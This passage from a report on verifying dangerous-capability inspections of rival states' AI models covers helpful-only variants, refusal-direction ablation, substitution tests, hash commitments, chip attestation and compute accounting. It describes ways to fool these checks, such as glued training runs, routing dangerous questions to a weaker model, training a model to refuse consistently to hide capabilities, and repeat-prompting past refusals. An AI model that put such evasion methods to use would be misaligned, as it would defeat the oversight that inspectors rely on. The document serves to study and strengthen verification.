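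For a helpful-only variant, the first checkpoint should be the production model and the last should be the variant. Anti-refusal training can be short, as it was for OpenAI's gpt-oss, so an inspector might be able to repeat all of it. The inspector could then check the training data for material unrelated to refusals, such as wrong answers to technical questions. This would require experts who can recognise a wrong answer about a weapon, and the laboratory would have to show them its examples of harmful answers.

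A dishonest laboratory could try to fake the training record. Baker and colleagues describe "glue-ing" attacks, in which a developer joins segments of different training runs and presents them as one. Each segment reproduces correctly, so rerunning a random sample of segments will probably miss the false joins. They suggest running tests that need little compute on every segment, such as checking whether the weights jump abruptly. In another attack, the declared training code copies precomputed weights that the developer has hidden in the data, instead of training the model.

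One of the best defences is to make the order of the training data verifiably random, which defeats any attack that relies on arranging the data in a particular sequence. But in reinforcement learning, the model often generates new data at each stage of training, so the full dataset can't be shuffled in advance. Several of the helpful-only variants described earlier went through reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues think other checks on the data might fill this gap, but note that these defences have had only limited testing.

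### Statistical tests on the answers

An auditor can gather evidence for the service claim by collecting answers from the service and testing whether the advertised model could plausibly have written them. Researchers have developed such tests mainly for customers who pay for one model and suspect they are getting a cheaper one.

Cai and colleagues found that tests using only a model's text output detect crude substitutions but miss subtle ones. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers to recognise models by their style, with about 98% accuracy between different models and about 80% between larger and smaller models of the same series. When Cai and colleagues tried this on models and their quantized copies, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

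They also tested maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two collections of texts are. On smaller models, it detected a quantized substitute less than 20% of the time, even when the substitute wrote every answer. It did better on larger models, but when only 20% of the answers came from the substitute and the rest were genuine, it detected the substitution about 5% of the time, the same as the false alarm rate allowed for an honest service.

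Asking a model to identify itself was no more reliable. The models could usually name their developer but not their size or version, and a system prompt that assigned a false identity often stopped them from naming even the developer correctly.

A provider can also recognise an auditor's questions and send only those to the genuine model. In an inspection, a laboratory that wanted a low score would use the genuine model for harmless questions and a weaker one for dangerous questions. An identity test on harmless questions would then pass even though a different model had taken the capability test, so the inspector has to check identity on the same answers that determine the score.

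Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a more sensitive test for services that swap only some of their answers. The auditor runs the claimed model on a finished answer and measures how surprising each token is. If the model gave a token the probability p, its surprisal is s = −log p. The model's own probabilities also give the surprisal to expect at that position, H, and its variance, σ². Adding over all the tokens of an answer gives a score:

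z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

Suppose an answer's expected total surprisal under the claimed model is 80, with a standard deviation of 10, and the actual total is 115. Then z = 3.5, which would be unusual for an answer generated by that model.

Honest providers use different settings, which also make answers more or less surprising. The method adjusts for this by finding the temperature (a setting for the randomness of the output) at which the scores of the whole batch centre on zero. It then counts the answers with z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider would produce. Mei and colleagues set this threshold by simulating 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

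On 26 honest services, the method raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. The table shows how often it detected substitution with 200 requests when the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B and the answers were up to 400 tokens long.

| Substitute | 5% of answers swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous release (Qwen3.6-27B), from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous release, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |
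| Smaller sibling (Qwen3.8-Flash) | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Another company's model (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | 94% | 100% | 100% |

The method easily detected unrelated models but almost never detected the previous release when it came from the developer's own platform. Doubling the number of requests to 400 did not help. This failure is the most worrying result for an inspection, because any established laboratory has an older release on its own servers ready to substitute. Detection depends on the type of request, however: with answers of at most 30 tokens, the method detected the previous release 42% of the time at a 10% swap rate.

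The study's audit may also help detect hidden instructions, which could make the model underperform under either method. One service openly added its own system prompt to every request, and the audit flagged that service 79% of the time on short answers and 99% on long ones. Hidden instructions can therefore leave statistical traces, although this is only one service and its instructions may have been unusually intrusive.

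The main obstacle is that the auditor needs the claimed model's weights to compute the scores. Cai and colleagues' strongest software test also needs them, because it compares the token probabilities a service reports with those from a reference copy. An inspector therefore cannot run either test on a rival's closed model from outside. Someone would have to score the answers in a place where the laboratory is willing to put its weights, and such a place would also make more direct checks possible.

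### Commitments and repeated answers

A cryptographic commitment fixes the declared model before the tests begin. The laboratory passes its file of weights θ through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, and gives the string to the inspector:

c = hash(θ)

Changing even one weight would produce a different string, and with a secure hash function nobody can feasibly construct another file that produces the same string. The laboratory can therefore hand over c without revealing the weights, and it can't later claim to have declared a different model. Scher and Thiergart propose also hashing the code that runs the model, and comparing the hashes from training, testing and deployment. An inspector would also want the hash to cover the system prompt.

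A commitment doesn't show which model wrote an answer, since the laboratory could hash its production model and then serve another. To connect the two, the inspector can have some of the answers repeated. Combining Scher and Thiergart's hashes with Baker and colleagues' re-execution gives the following procedure:

1. The laboratory gives the inspector its commitments to the weights and the code.
2. It runs the capability test and records every request, every answer and the random seeds, which are the numbers that determine the model's random choices of tokens.
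3. Once the laboratory can no longer change these records, the inspector selects some of the answers at random.
4. A trusted cluster loads the weights, checks them against the commitment and repeats the selected answers.
5. The cluster reports whether the answers match, and releases little else.

Baker and colleagues use the term "trusted cluster" for a small group of computers that both sides have secured. The inspecting side supplies and operates the machines, so it can rely on the results. The developer supervises their use and restricts what information leaves, so that its weights stay confidential.

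The number of answers to repeat depends on how many the laboratory might have swapped. If a fraction p of the answers came from another model, and every repeat of a swapped answer exposes it, then n random repeats find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.05 and n = 60, this probability is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The inspector would need about 300 repeats to reach the same confidence if only 1% of the answers were false. If a repeat exposes a swapped answer only half the time, perhaps because the substitute is very similar to the declared model, the probability that 60 repeats find one falls from about 95% to about 78%.

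A random sample is inefficient if the laboratory swaps answers only on the most dangerous questions. The inspector can instead recheck every answer that affects its conclusion. This need not take much computation, because a model can check all the tokens of a finished answer in a single pass, whereas it has to write them one at a time.

The comparison also has to allow for differences that arise without cheating. Cai and colleagues set Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to always choose the most probable token, which should remove all randomness. Yet in 100 requests, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies. One reason is rounding. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000, because each sum is rounded down. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Different chips and programs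 add numbers in different orders, and a tiny discrepancy can change which token is most probable, after which the two answers diverge.

Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to exact repetition and conclude that developers could eliminate all of them fairly easily. For example, a developer could use whole-number arithmetic to avoid rounding errors, and could repeat complete batches of requests, because some models process a request differently depending on what else is in the batch. The developer would have to run its model this way during the test, and the inspector would want to confirm that the changes had not made the model less capable.

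Alternatively, the inspector can measure the differences and accept small ones. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, worked out which differences can arise legitimately and tested their method on open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They designed it to catch an attacker who smuggles weights out of a data centre by hiding them in ordinary answers, but they say it can also detect other anomalies. Tolerating larger differences makes it easier for a laboratory to substitute a nearly identical model.

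*DiFR* (2025) describes a similar method for spot checks of companies that serve open-weight models. It checks only a random sample of answers, because a systematic fault would show up in the sample. That is reasonable for detecting a software bug or a company that quantizes its model to save money, but less reassuring when a laboratory can choose which requests to answer dishonestly.

Baker and colleagues warn that repeating answers also has a loophole, because a developer could submit code that passes safety-related questions to a safer model. A trusted cluster running that code would make the same switch and reproduce the same answers, so every check would succeed. The inspector therefore has to examine the code as well as the weights. They think this is easier than finding hidden functions in software generally, because the inspector only needs to know what the code did on the recorded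 requests. One option is to alter part of the declared weights and see whether the answers change as expected. If a second model had written the answers, the change would have no effect.

If the trusted cluster is large enough, the inspector could skip the repeats and run the whole capability test there, on weights that match the commitment. Repeating a sample is more useful when the test involves long agent tasks that need the laboratory's own servers and tools.

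### Attestation by the chips

Hardware attestation would let the laboratory prove what its machines are running. It depends on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that protects the programs inside it from being read or altered. When the model starts, the chip computes a hash of the code and weights, then signs the hash with a private key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with the laboratory's commitment. In principle, this covers every answer instead of a sample, and the weights never leave the laboratory.

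The slowdown seems acceptable. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on a single Nvidia H100 chip with and without this protection. The protected model generated 15% fewer tokens per second with one request at a time, but only 3% fewer with 64 simultaneous requests. The first token arrived 9% to 16% later.

Cai and colleagues consider attestation the most robust defence against substitution, although it requires trusting the manufacturer of the chip instead of the company that runs the model. That may be an improvement for a customer of an American cloud company. In an inspection between rivals, however, the manufacturer may be in the laboratory's country and subject to the same government.

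The laboratory would also have the chips in its own building, where it could open them and look for the private key. If it found the key, it could sign a false hash. Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia did not design its version, Confidential Computing, to withstand advanced physical attacks. When they wrote in November 2024, it also worked only on single chips, whereas large models run on many at once.

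Similar security features have often failed. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security chip in 2020, and that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of this technology in 2024. They also note that leading AI chips lack a separate region for security functions, though several experts they interviewed recommended one.

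Attestation has been tried in practice at least once. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, on a pilot that used attestation in confidential safety evaluations. All the participants were cooperating, so the pilot could show that the software works but not that it would withstand a state trying to deceive the inspector.

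### Checking that the host applied the edit

Hosted activation access needs a further check because the host may not apply the requested edit, even if the inspector knows that the machine is running the committed production model. The host could leave the edit out of some layers, apply it at half strength or switch it off partway through a long task. The model would then continue to refuse, and the inspector might attribute this to a defence against ablation. The host could also add a second edit that makes the model less capable. Even an honest host could make a mistake, since Shi and colleagues found that a conventional implementation of ablation can miss much of what it should edit.

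There appears to be no published protocol for this check, so what follows is inferred from the methods for unedited models. The host could return some of the changed activations, written h′ in the formula for ablation, and the inspector could check that h′·r is zero, where r is the refusal direction. This would show only that the host can do the subtraction, because it could return the correct numbers and still continue the computation with the old ones.

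A better method is to repeat some of the answers on a trusted cluster with the edit switched on. The inspector knows both what the model should do with the edit and what it would do without it, so the cluster can test which version explains the answer better:

Λ = Σ [log p(token with the edit) − log p(token without the edit)]

The sum runs over all the tokens of the answer. If Λ is clearly positive, the edited model was more likely to have written the answer, and if it is clearly negative, the host probably left the edit off. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens and the edited model gives each one a probability 2% higher on average. Then Λ is about 500 × 0.02 = 10, which makes the answer roughly 22,000 times as likely with the edit as without it. Harmless answers may hardly differ between the two versions, so the inspector should choose answers to requests that the unedited model tends to refuse.

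This test compares only two possibilities, so a host that applied the edit and also weakened the model would still get a positive Λ. The cluster therefore also has to check that the answer matches the edited model closely. To allow this, the laboratory's commitment should include the edit's direction r, layers and strength. With attestation, the chip would have to include the same information in the hash it signs.

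### Undeclared stronger models

An inspector can compare the declared model with the one that the laboratory's customers use. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating some tests through the public service after deployment and checking whether the results are similar. This would expose a laboratory that declared an old model while selling a new one. It would not expose a laboratory that kept its best model private, because testing one model cannot show that no better one exists.

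Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared work into two tasks. One is to make sure that known data centres are not doing more than their owners say, and the other is to make sure that there are no hidden ones.

For known data centres, they propose compute accounting, which compares the computing time available with the time that the declared work should have taken. If a declared task requires D operations, each chip can perform P operations per hour, and the work uses a fraction u of that capacity, then the task accounts for

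D / (P × u) chip-hours

For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose the laboratory declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations and each chip can perform up to 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour. If the chips average 40% of that speed (u = 0.4), the run accounts for about 6.9 million chip-hours and leaves 4% of the total unexplained. If u is 0.5, the run accounts for 5.6 million and leaves 23% unexplained, which could be enough to train another model. Real values of u range from less than 0.01 to about 0.9, so the result depends heavily on an estimate that the laboratory has reason to dispute.

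Compute accounting is also designed for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a model the laboratory trained before monitoring began could probably stay in use unnoticed.

Finding hidden data centres is a job for intelligence services and insiders. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect unauthorised training and data centres. A state can use five of them without the other side's permission: satellite and other remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. The paper also gives a way to evade each method. For example, a state could put a data centre underground and release its heat into a large body of water, or build it inside a power plant to disguise its electricity use.

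Intelligence services could also look for the effects of a stronger model. Scher and Thiergart think that wide economic or military use might be easy to notice, but that use for cyber operations or for developing more AI would be hard to detect. A state would also have good reason to keep a model secret if it used the model for those purposes.

Insiders may be the best source of evidence about whether a stronger model exists. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the technical reports on several well-known models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Any of them might reveal a stronger model, deliberately or in an interview. A state could reduce the risk of exposure by using a small, closely watched team, and as AI takes over more of the work, fewer people may need to know.

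### Which technologies are ready

Baker and colleagues divide verification into subgoals that cover all large-scale AI development, not just capability tests. The three identity claims fit into this scheme, as does the capability test itself, under subgoal 1.B (verifying that declared models have the required properties). The last column lists technologies they regard as open problems.

| Identity claim | Subgoal in Baker and colleagues | Main technical methods | Still unready |
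|---|---|---|---|
| Service | 1.A.2: declared use of a model is accurate | Repeat sampled answers; signed certificates from the chips | Tests for code and data designed to fool re-execution; trusted clusters; well-vetted security features in AI chips |
| Descent | 1.A.1: declared training is accurate | Repeat segments of the training | Tests for code and data designed to fool re-execution; trusted clusters |
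| Disclosure | 2.A: no undeclared large-scale work in known clusters; 2.B: no undeclared clusters | Compute accounting; devices that record traffic between chips; tracking chips from the factory | Models of how much power and time a task should take; suitable sensors and recording devices; tamper-proof enclosures |

A developer that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to get caught, so a set of checks is about as strong as its weakest one. Improving the proof of service would therefore add little if the developer could keep its best model undeclared.

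Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, and expect that states could eventually have six largely independent layers of verification. Three use technology in the chips or attached to them, and three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. But they expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress, and they report that most of the open problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025. The human layers could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

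Scher and Thiergart reached a similar view in 2024. They rated it moderately feasible to prove that the same model was trained, tested and deployed, and estimated that such proof was one to four years away. They thought the problem was largely solved in principle, but doubted whether existing chips were secure enough to resist a state.

Inspecting a single model would require less than Baker and colleagues' full scheme. A trusted cluster that can hold the model could provide evidence for service, descent and the inspector's edit without new chips or sensors in the laboratory's data centres. Disclosure has no similar shortcut, because a stronger model could be on any suitable machines the rival state controls.

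## Secrecy and mistrust between rival states

A company that volunteers its model for testing usually gains from learning about the model's dangers. It can correct a problem before release, and a credible outside test reassures customers and regulators. A high score for dangerous capabilities may delay the release, so the company has some reason to want a low one, but it would also suffer if a serious danger went unnoticed. Under an agreement that restricted dangerous models, a laboratory would have much more to lose from a high score. It might have to limit or withdraw its best model, and its government might lose a military or intelligence tool.

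### When a low score pays

Let B be the benefit to the laboratory and its government of a falsely low score, C the cost of getting caught, and p the probability that the inspector catches them. Cheating pays on average if

(1 − p)B > pC

which is the same as p < B / (B + C). If the benefit and the cost are equal, the inspector has to catch more than half of all attempts to make cheating unprofitable. If it catches only 10%, the cost has to be more than nine times the benefit.

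Governments don't calculate this precisely, but the formula shows why the form of cheating matters. A laboratory that deliberately trains its helpful-only variant badly can blame poor work, so both p and C are low. To cheat when the inspector uses refusal-direction ablation, the laboratory would more often have to do something it could not excuse, such as secretly switching off the edit or sending some requests to another model. The main exception is training the production model to resist ablation, which the laboratory could defend as a safety measure.

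### When a high score pays

A state may also want its models to look more dangerous than they are. A rival that believes a model can find and exploit flaws in its networks may hesitate to start a conflict. This motive is strongest where a high score brings no restrictions. Under an agreement that restricted dangerous models, a successful bluff would get the state's own model restricted, though the state could still boast about the model in public while aiming for a low score in the inspection.

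The available evidence concerns commercial claims rather than deterrence. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's results put it about level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI's put it about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 90% on the public GPQA science questions, against 91% for Claude Opus 4.6, but 44% against 60% on PortBench, a non-public test of rewriting software in another programming language. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it did not choose them for their results. The gap between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's doesn't prove that DeepSeek meant to mislead anyone, since developers tend to publish the benchmarks on which they do well.

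Non-public questions are a good defence against inflated scores, because a laboratory can't train a model on questions it hasn't seen, and the model needs some ability to answer them correctly. They are a much weaker defence against understated scores, because a model can give a wrong answer to any question.

The laboratory could also inflate a helpful-only variant's score by training it on weapons material that was left out of the production model's training. Ablation adds no training, so a high score from the edited production model would be better evidence of what the deployed model can do, as long as the laboratory had not connected human experts or a stronger model to the interface.

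An inspector can also compare a model's results with its advertised scores. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA result to check that it had set up V4 Pro correctly. An inspector could do the same on a laboratory's own machines, and if the model fell short of its advertised scores, the laboratory would have to explain the difference. This works only for subjects where the laboratory publishes scores. Z.ai, another Chinese company, published no cyber benchmark scores for its open-weight model GLM-5.2, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

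### The inspector's motives

The laboratory has reasons to distrust the inspector too. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three earlier DeepSeek models. US Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, announced that the evaluation showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The test results may be sound, but a Chinese laboratory would expect the American government to use any findings against it. Under a restriction agreement, the inspector's government would have a reason to exaggerate the danger, because a high score would hold back a competitor.

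A government can also keep results to itself. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security, a law and policy journal, that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results stayed inside the government for months while Commerce Department leaders failed to reach a decision.

An international body might be a more acceptable inspector than a rival state, although the existing network of government institutes has no Chinese member. Any laboratory would want to reproduce a result that led to restrictions. It could easily do so if the test used its own helpful-only variant. If the inspector removed refusals by ablation, the laboratory would need the inspector's refusal direction and settings, and it could object that it never deploys the edited version of its production model.

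### What the laboratory puts at risk

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, has rated the risks developers take when they give outsiders access to a model. The ratings, published in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draw on three workshops and advice from 39 experts. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert rate a risk high if the access is a primary means of attack and the attack would be much harder without it, medium if the access makes the attack meaningfully easier, and low if it contributes only indirectly. The table gives the ratings most relevant to an inspection, with a dash where they considered the risk not applicable.

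| Type of access | Model theft | Learning how to build a similar model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Use for real attacks | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending requests and reading outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium |
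| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. They considered only closed models and left out access by government regulators and law enforcement. Google supported the project. Another RUSI publication, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, also separates access by governments from access by independent evaluators and notes that laboratories have handled the two differently.

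The omission matters because the matrix assumes a well-meaning evaluator. Hurel and colleagues list state-sponsored groups among the main threats in almost every category, and they worry that such a group might steal an evaluator's login. In an inspection between rivals, the evaluator may already work for a hostile state.

Some of the protections they recommend would therefore work poorly between rival states. A contract that requires evaluators to respect intellectual property and destroy data offers little protection if no court can enforce it against a foreign government. They also suggest that evaluators report dual-use capabilities, which have both peaceful and harmful applications, to the developer within a set number of hours of discovering them. This is sensible between companies and their testers, but an inspector who did it would be telling a rival state about a weapon it might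 not know it had.

### A helpful-only variant in foreign hands

Testing a helpful-only variant through a chat window or an API belongs in the first row of the table, which has one of the lowest overall levels of risk. But the table has no separate row for models without refusals. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of bypassing safeguards as high for this kind of access, and a developer that supplies a helpful-only variant has already removed many of those safeguards. The risk of the model being used in attacks is probably also higher than their medium rating.

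A laboratory that gave the inspector a copy of the model's weights could never be sure that all copies had been returned or deleted. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the weights later appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The inspector's government could use a copy of a frontier helpful-only variant for its own attacks and train it further.

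If the laboratory hosts the variant, it can limit the number of requests, monitor how the inspector uses the model and cut off access, but the inspector still keeps the answers. If the model writes a working exploit for a software flaw during a test, the transcript contains that exploit. A state with its own scientists might gain more from a few good answers to problems they were stuck on than from any amount of basic advice.

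The tested model's answers could also help train another model, a process called distillation. Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in 2025 that DeepSeek may have used automated requests to distil OpenAI's models. Limiting requests would make distillation harder, but it would also allow fewer tests and repeat attempts.

Governments already worry about foreigners using models that still have their safeguards. In 2026 the US government restricted access to some American frontier models by nationality, and SC Magazine UK attributed the restrictions to fears that users would jailbreak the models (trick them into ignoring their safety training). A government with that fear would be very reluctant to let a rival use a model without safeguards.

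### What activations reveal

Hosted activation access also puts the model's design at risk. Suppose a model has 80 layers and each activation contains 8,192 numbers. Every token then produces 655,360 numbers, or about 1.3 megabytes at two bytes each, so 10,000 tokens would produce about 13 gigabytes. From these activations, a rival could learn how many layers the model has and how wide each one is. It could also train a copy to imitate the activations as well as the words, which would probably teach the copy more than the text alone.

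The high theft rating for reading internals covers access to the weights and the full architecture, so it overstates the risk of an interface built only for ablation. The refusal direction in the example is a single list of 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes, and no other activations have to leave the laboratory's machines. Such an interface would still reveal the width of the model, but ordinary access carries some risk too. Hurel and colleagues cite researchers who stole part of a production language model through its API.

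They consider changing a model's internals the riskiest type of access overall. This includes fine-tuning and changes to safety controls, which an attacker could use to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. An edit to the activations does not change the weights and disappears when the session ends, so an interface that could only subtract one approved direction from the activations would carry little risk of lasting damage.

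Ablation would still give the foreign inspector the use of a compliant model, because the edited production model answers harmful requests just as a helpful-only variant does. Ablation does avoid creating a second file of dangerous weights that someone could steal, but this is only a small advantage, since a thief who stole the production model could easily remove its refusals.

### What test questions reveal

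Hurel and colleagues examine only the developer's risks, but testing can also expose the inspector's secrets. If the tests run on the laboratory's machines, the host can read the questions. A question about one difficult step in growing a pathogen shows that the inspector's government knows about the step and may know how to get past it. A cyber task built on an unpublished software flaw reveals the flaw to the host. Together, the questions show which attacks the inspector's government fears.

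The host could also use the questions to train its next model to fail them, or similar ones, before the next inspection, so a confidential test may be fully reliable only once. The inspector can at least keep the marking scheme on its own computers, because the model doesn't need the correct answers to take the test.

Measures that protect the laboratory make this problem worse. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging the evaluator's sessions and reviewing the pattern of its requests, which would help the laboratory notice an attempt to copy the model but would also require it to record what the inspector sends. Running the tests on a trusted cluster could protect both sides, but only if the laboratory agreed to put its weights there.

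The inspector could use published questions, which reveal little, but the laboratory may already have trained its model on them. The inspector could also hide the sensitive questions among harmless ones. If 50 of 1,000 questions are sensitive, a host that picks one at random has a 5% chance of finding a sensitive one, but a weapons scientist who reads all 1,000 will be much better at identifying them.

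The capability test exposes the same questions under either method, so this problem hardly affects the choice between them. Ablation requires extra sample requests to find the refusal direction, but these can come from public collections, as they did in much of the research on open-weight models.

### How governments test Chinese models now

Governments avoid most of these difficulties when a model's weights are published. For its evaluation of GLM-5.2 in July 2026, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's API, so Z.ai could not read the questions, add hidden instructions or answer with a different model. CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing some of Z.ai's published scores. It also used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics, because scores were 5–10% lower without it.

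The table shows how the published evaluations dealt with refusals.

| Evaluation | Chinese models | Treatment of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Separate jailbreak test, in which R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests |
| CAISI, December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | None described |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | None described |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Trained refusals left in place and measured separately |
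| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Repeated the tasks that V4 Pro refused |
| Joint UK–US test, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Reported that safeguards did not prevent attempts at cyber tasks |

None of these evaluations describes testing a helpful-only variant or using refusal-direction ablation. Published weights would have allowed both for every model in the table except Kimi K3, whose weights were not yet public. CAISI states that it tested no version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. It ran the American comparison models with their filters off, but they too kept their trained-in refusals.

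For cyber tests, this probably made little difference. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but none of 10 tasks that asked it to build an exploit step by step. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused short cyber tasks, mainly ones that involved working out how a finished program functions, but that a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusals.

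Repeating a request gets past refusals only when the model refuses inconsistently. If it refuses each independent attempt with probability r, it refuses all k attempts with probability rᵏ. Five attempts all fail about 0.2% of the time when r = 0.3, but 95% of the time when r = 0.99. A laboratory that wanted to hide a capability would train the model to refuse almost every time, and the inspector would then need a helpful-only variant, ablation or fine-tuning.

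AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI thinks this slightly underestimates the two models because it did not tune its methods to them. The result is also based partly on long simulated attacks, where a model may get stuck because it lacks cyber skill or because it plans poorly.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models it tested. The benchmark measured only compliance and detail, not whether the answers were correct, so it shows little about how useful the model's help would be. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, adds a reason to test in several languages. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, compared with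 7% in English.

### Models without published weights

The two governments tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, without its weights. Moonshot opened the model to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. The two institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, but they did not explain the restriction or name the host.

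Even this limited test produced useful results. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of 10 attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best comparison models did so in 20 tasks on average. The overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability came from that one set of tasks, so UK AISI and CAISI give it a wider margin of error than the estimates for the other models.

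A rival's secret model would be much harder to assess than Kimi K3, which anyone could use even before Moonshot released the weights, as TechInformed reported. Moonshot wanted people to see what its model could do, but a laboratory that keeps a model for its government has no customers to impress, and no outsider can run the model without the laboratory's permission.

Tests of published models also can't show how far ahead the unpublished ones are. A laboratory may hold back its best model, or remove dangerous knowledge from a model before publishing its weights. A Chinese company that is completely open about one model could still be secretive about its next.

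### The US–China dialogue

In late September 2026, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. It would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments also agreed to open a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They had not yet settled which incidents would count or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the announcement.

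Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue. It also reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the topics might include uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

Both sides could have a reason to test honestly for misuse by terrorists. Neither government wants terrorists to make a pathogen with its own country's model, so each gains from finding that danger early, much as a company does in voluntary testing. But when the rival fears use by the state itself, that state again has a reason to understate what its model can do.

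By November, the plans included testing in a limited form. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes Bessent as expecting the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". They could then compare methods, such as how to count refusals or check a helpful-only variant for damage. The exchange would not require either country to let the other test its models, and the announced topics do not include such inspections. It is unclear whether the round of talks planned for November had taken place when Bessent spoke.

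Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting incidents, not broad cooperation on AI. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September summit might already have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allowed. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said the incident channel's survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. Inspecting a rival's model would expose far more sensitive information than warning the rival about an accident.

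### Which method a rival might accept

A laboratory could host a helpful-only variant for the inspector without revealing anything new about its model's design. American developers already supply such variants to testers, so asking a rival for one would not look like a special demand. The laboratory could also limit the inspector to an agreed number of queries and delete the variant afterwards.

These advantages come largely from the control the laboratory keeps, so the inspector's government would be accepting a result its rival could shape in advance. The laboratory's own government might still refuse, because a well-made variant would help foreign officials with the tasks that safety training is supposed to make the model refuse.

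The best argument for ablation is that the laboratory would not have to build anything dangerous. The inspector would use the production model, the edit would end with the session, and a narrow interface could keep almost all the activations private. The laboratory could record the exact edit and repeat the test if it disputed the result. The inspector also could not blame a low score on a badly trained variant.

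A cautious laboratory would reply that the interface might not stay narrow. If the first edit failed, the inspector would ask to try more directions, and finding the most precise ones requires gradients, which reveal more about the model. The laboratory would also have to build and secure a system that no outside evaluator is known to have piloted on a closed model, and a mistake could expose the weights. To avoid these risks, the laboratory could compute the refusal direction and apply the edit itself, but the inspector would again have to trust the laboratory or find another way to check its work.

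Mutual inspections would make each government more careful about what it demanded. If the United States demanded activation access to a Chinese model, China could ask for the same access to an American one. The country with the more advanced models would have more design secrets to lose, so it might prefer helpful-only variants even though it would learn less about its rival from them. The other country would have less to hide and might gain from asking for activation access, partly by learning how to build better models. On secrecy alone, both sides would probably find a hosted variant easier to accept, as long as each trusts the limits on what the other can do with it.

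## Using both methods in one inspection

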